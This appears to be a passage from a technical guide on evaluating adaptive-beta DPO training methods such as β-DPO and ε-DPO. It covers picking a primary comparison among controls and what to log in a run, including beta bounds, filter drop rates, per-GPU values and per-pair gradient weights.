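With six controls, the experimenter should choose the main comparison in advance, and the natural choice is the jointly tuned fixed beta. If success required beating all six, an adaptive method that was better than all of them would pass only 26% of the time, assuming independent tests with 80% power each. The other five comparisons are better used to explain a win.

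### What to log in an adaptive run

A win rate can't show whether the rule worked as described. The logs can, and they cost almost nothing to keep.

| Log | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest beta in each batch | Zero or below | The run is ignoring some labels or training towards the rejected response |
| Share of steps at beta's floor or ceiling | More than about half | The limit is setting beta, so the run is close to a fixed beta |
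| Shared beta at every step | A change of several-fold over the run | The method is acting largely as a schedule |
| Shared beta on each GPU | Different values at the same step | Each GPU is averaging over its own few pairs |
| Shares of pairs with beta raised, lowered and unchanged | Nearly all in one direction | Beta is drifting, with little difference between pairs |
| Share of pairs filtered out | Well above the setting | The filter is working on very small groups |

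β-DPO's formula has no lower limit, so its runs need the first check most. A developer who sees a negative beta should add a floor and restart the run, since later results would include the damage already done. In ε-DPO, a large share of unchanged pairs suggests that rounding is hiding the 1% perturbation.

The share of pairs the filter drops can show how many pairs it processes at a time, because the code has to keep a whole number of them. With β-DPO's default of keeping 80%, the filter keeps 51 pairs from a batch of 64 and drops 20%. If the code rounds down, it keeps 6 pairs from a group of 8 and drops 25%, and it keeps 1 from a group of 2 and drops half. A logged share of 50% would mean that the filter and the beta calculation are working on two pairs at a time.

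The log should also record the margins of the dropped pairs. If most of them lie far below the average, the filter is removing pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Reading a hundred of these pairs would show whether they are mislabeled or just hard.

It also helps to log each pair's gradient weight and its βΔ, which shows which side of the 1.28 threshold the pair is on. The code should compute the weight for each pair before averaging, as Kruzhilov recommends. At a beta of 0.1, two pairs with margins of 0 and 40 have an average σ(−βΔ) of 0.26. Using their average margin of 20 instead gives 0.12, which understates the batch's average weight by more than half.
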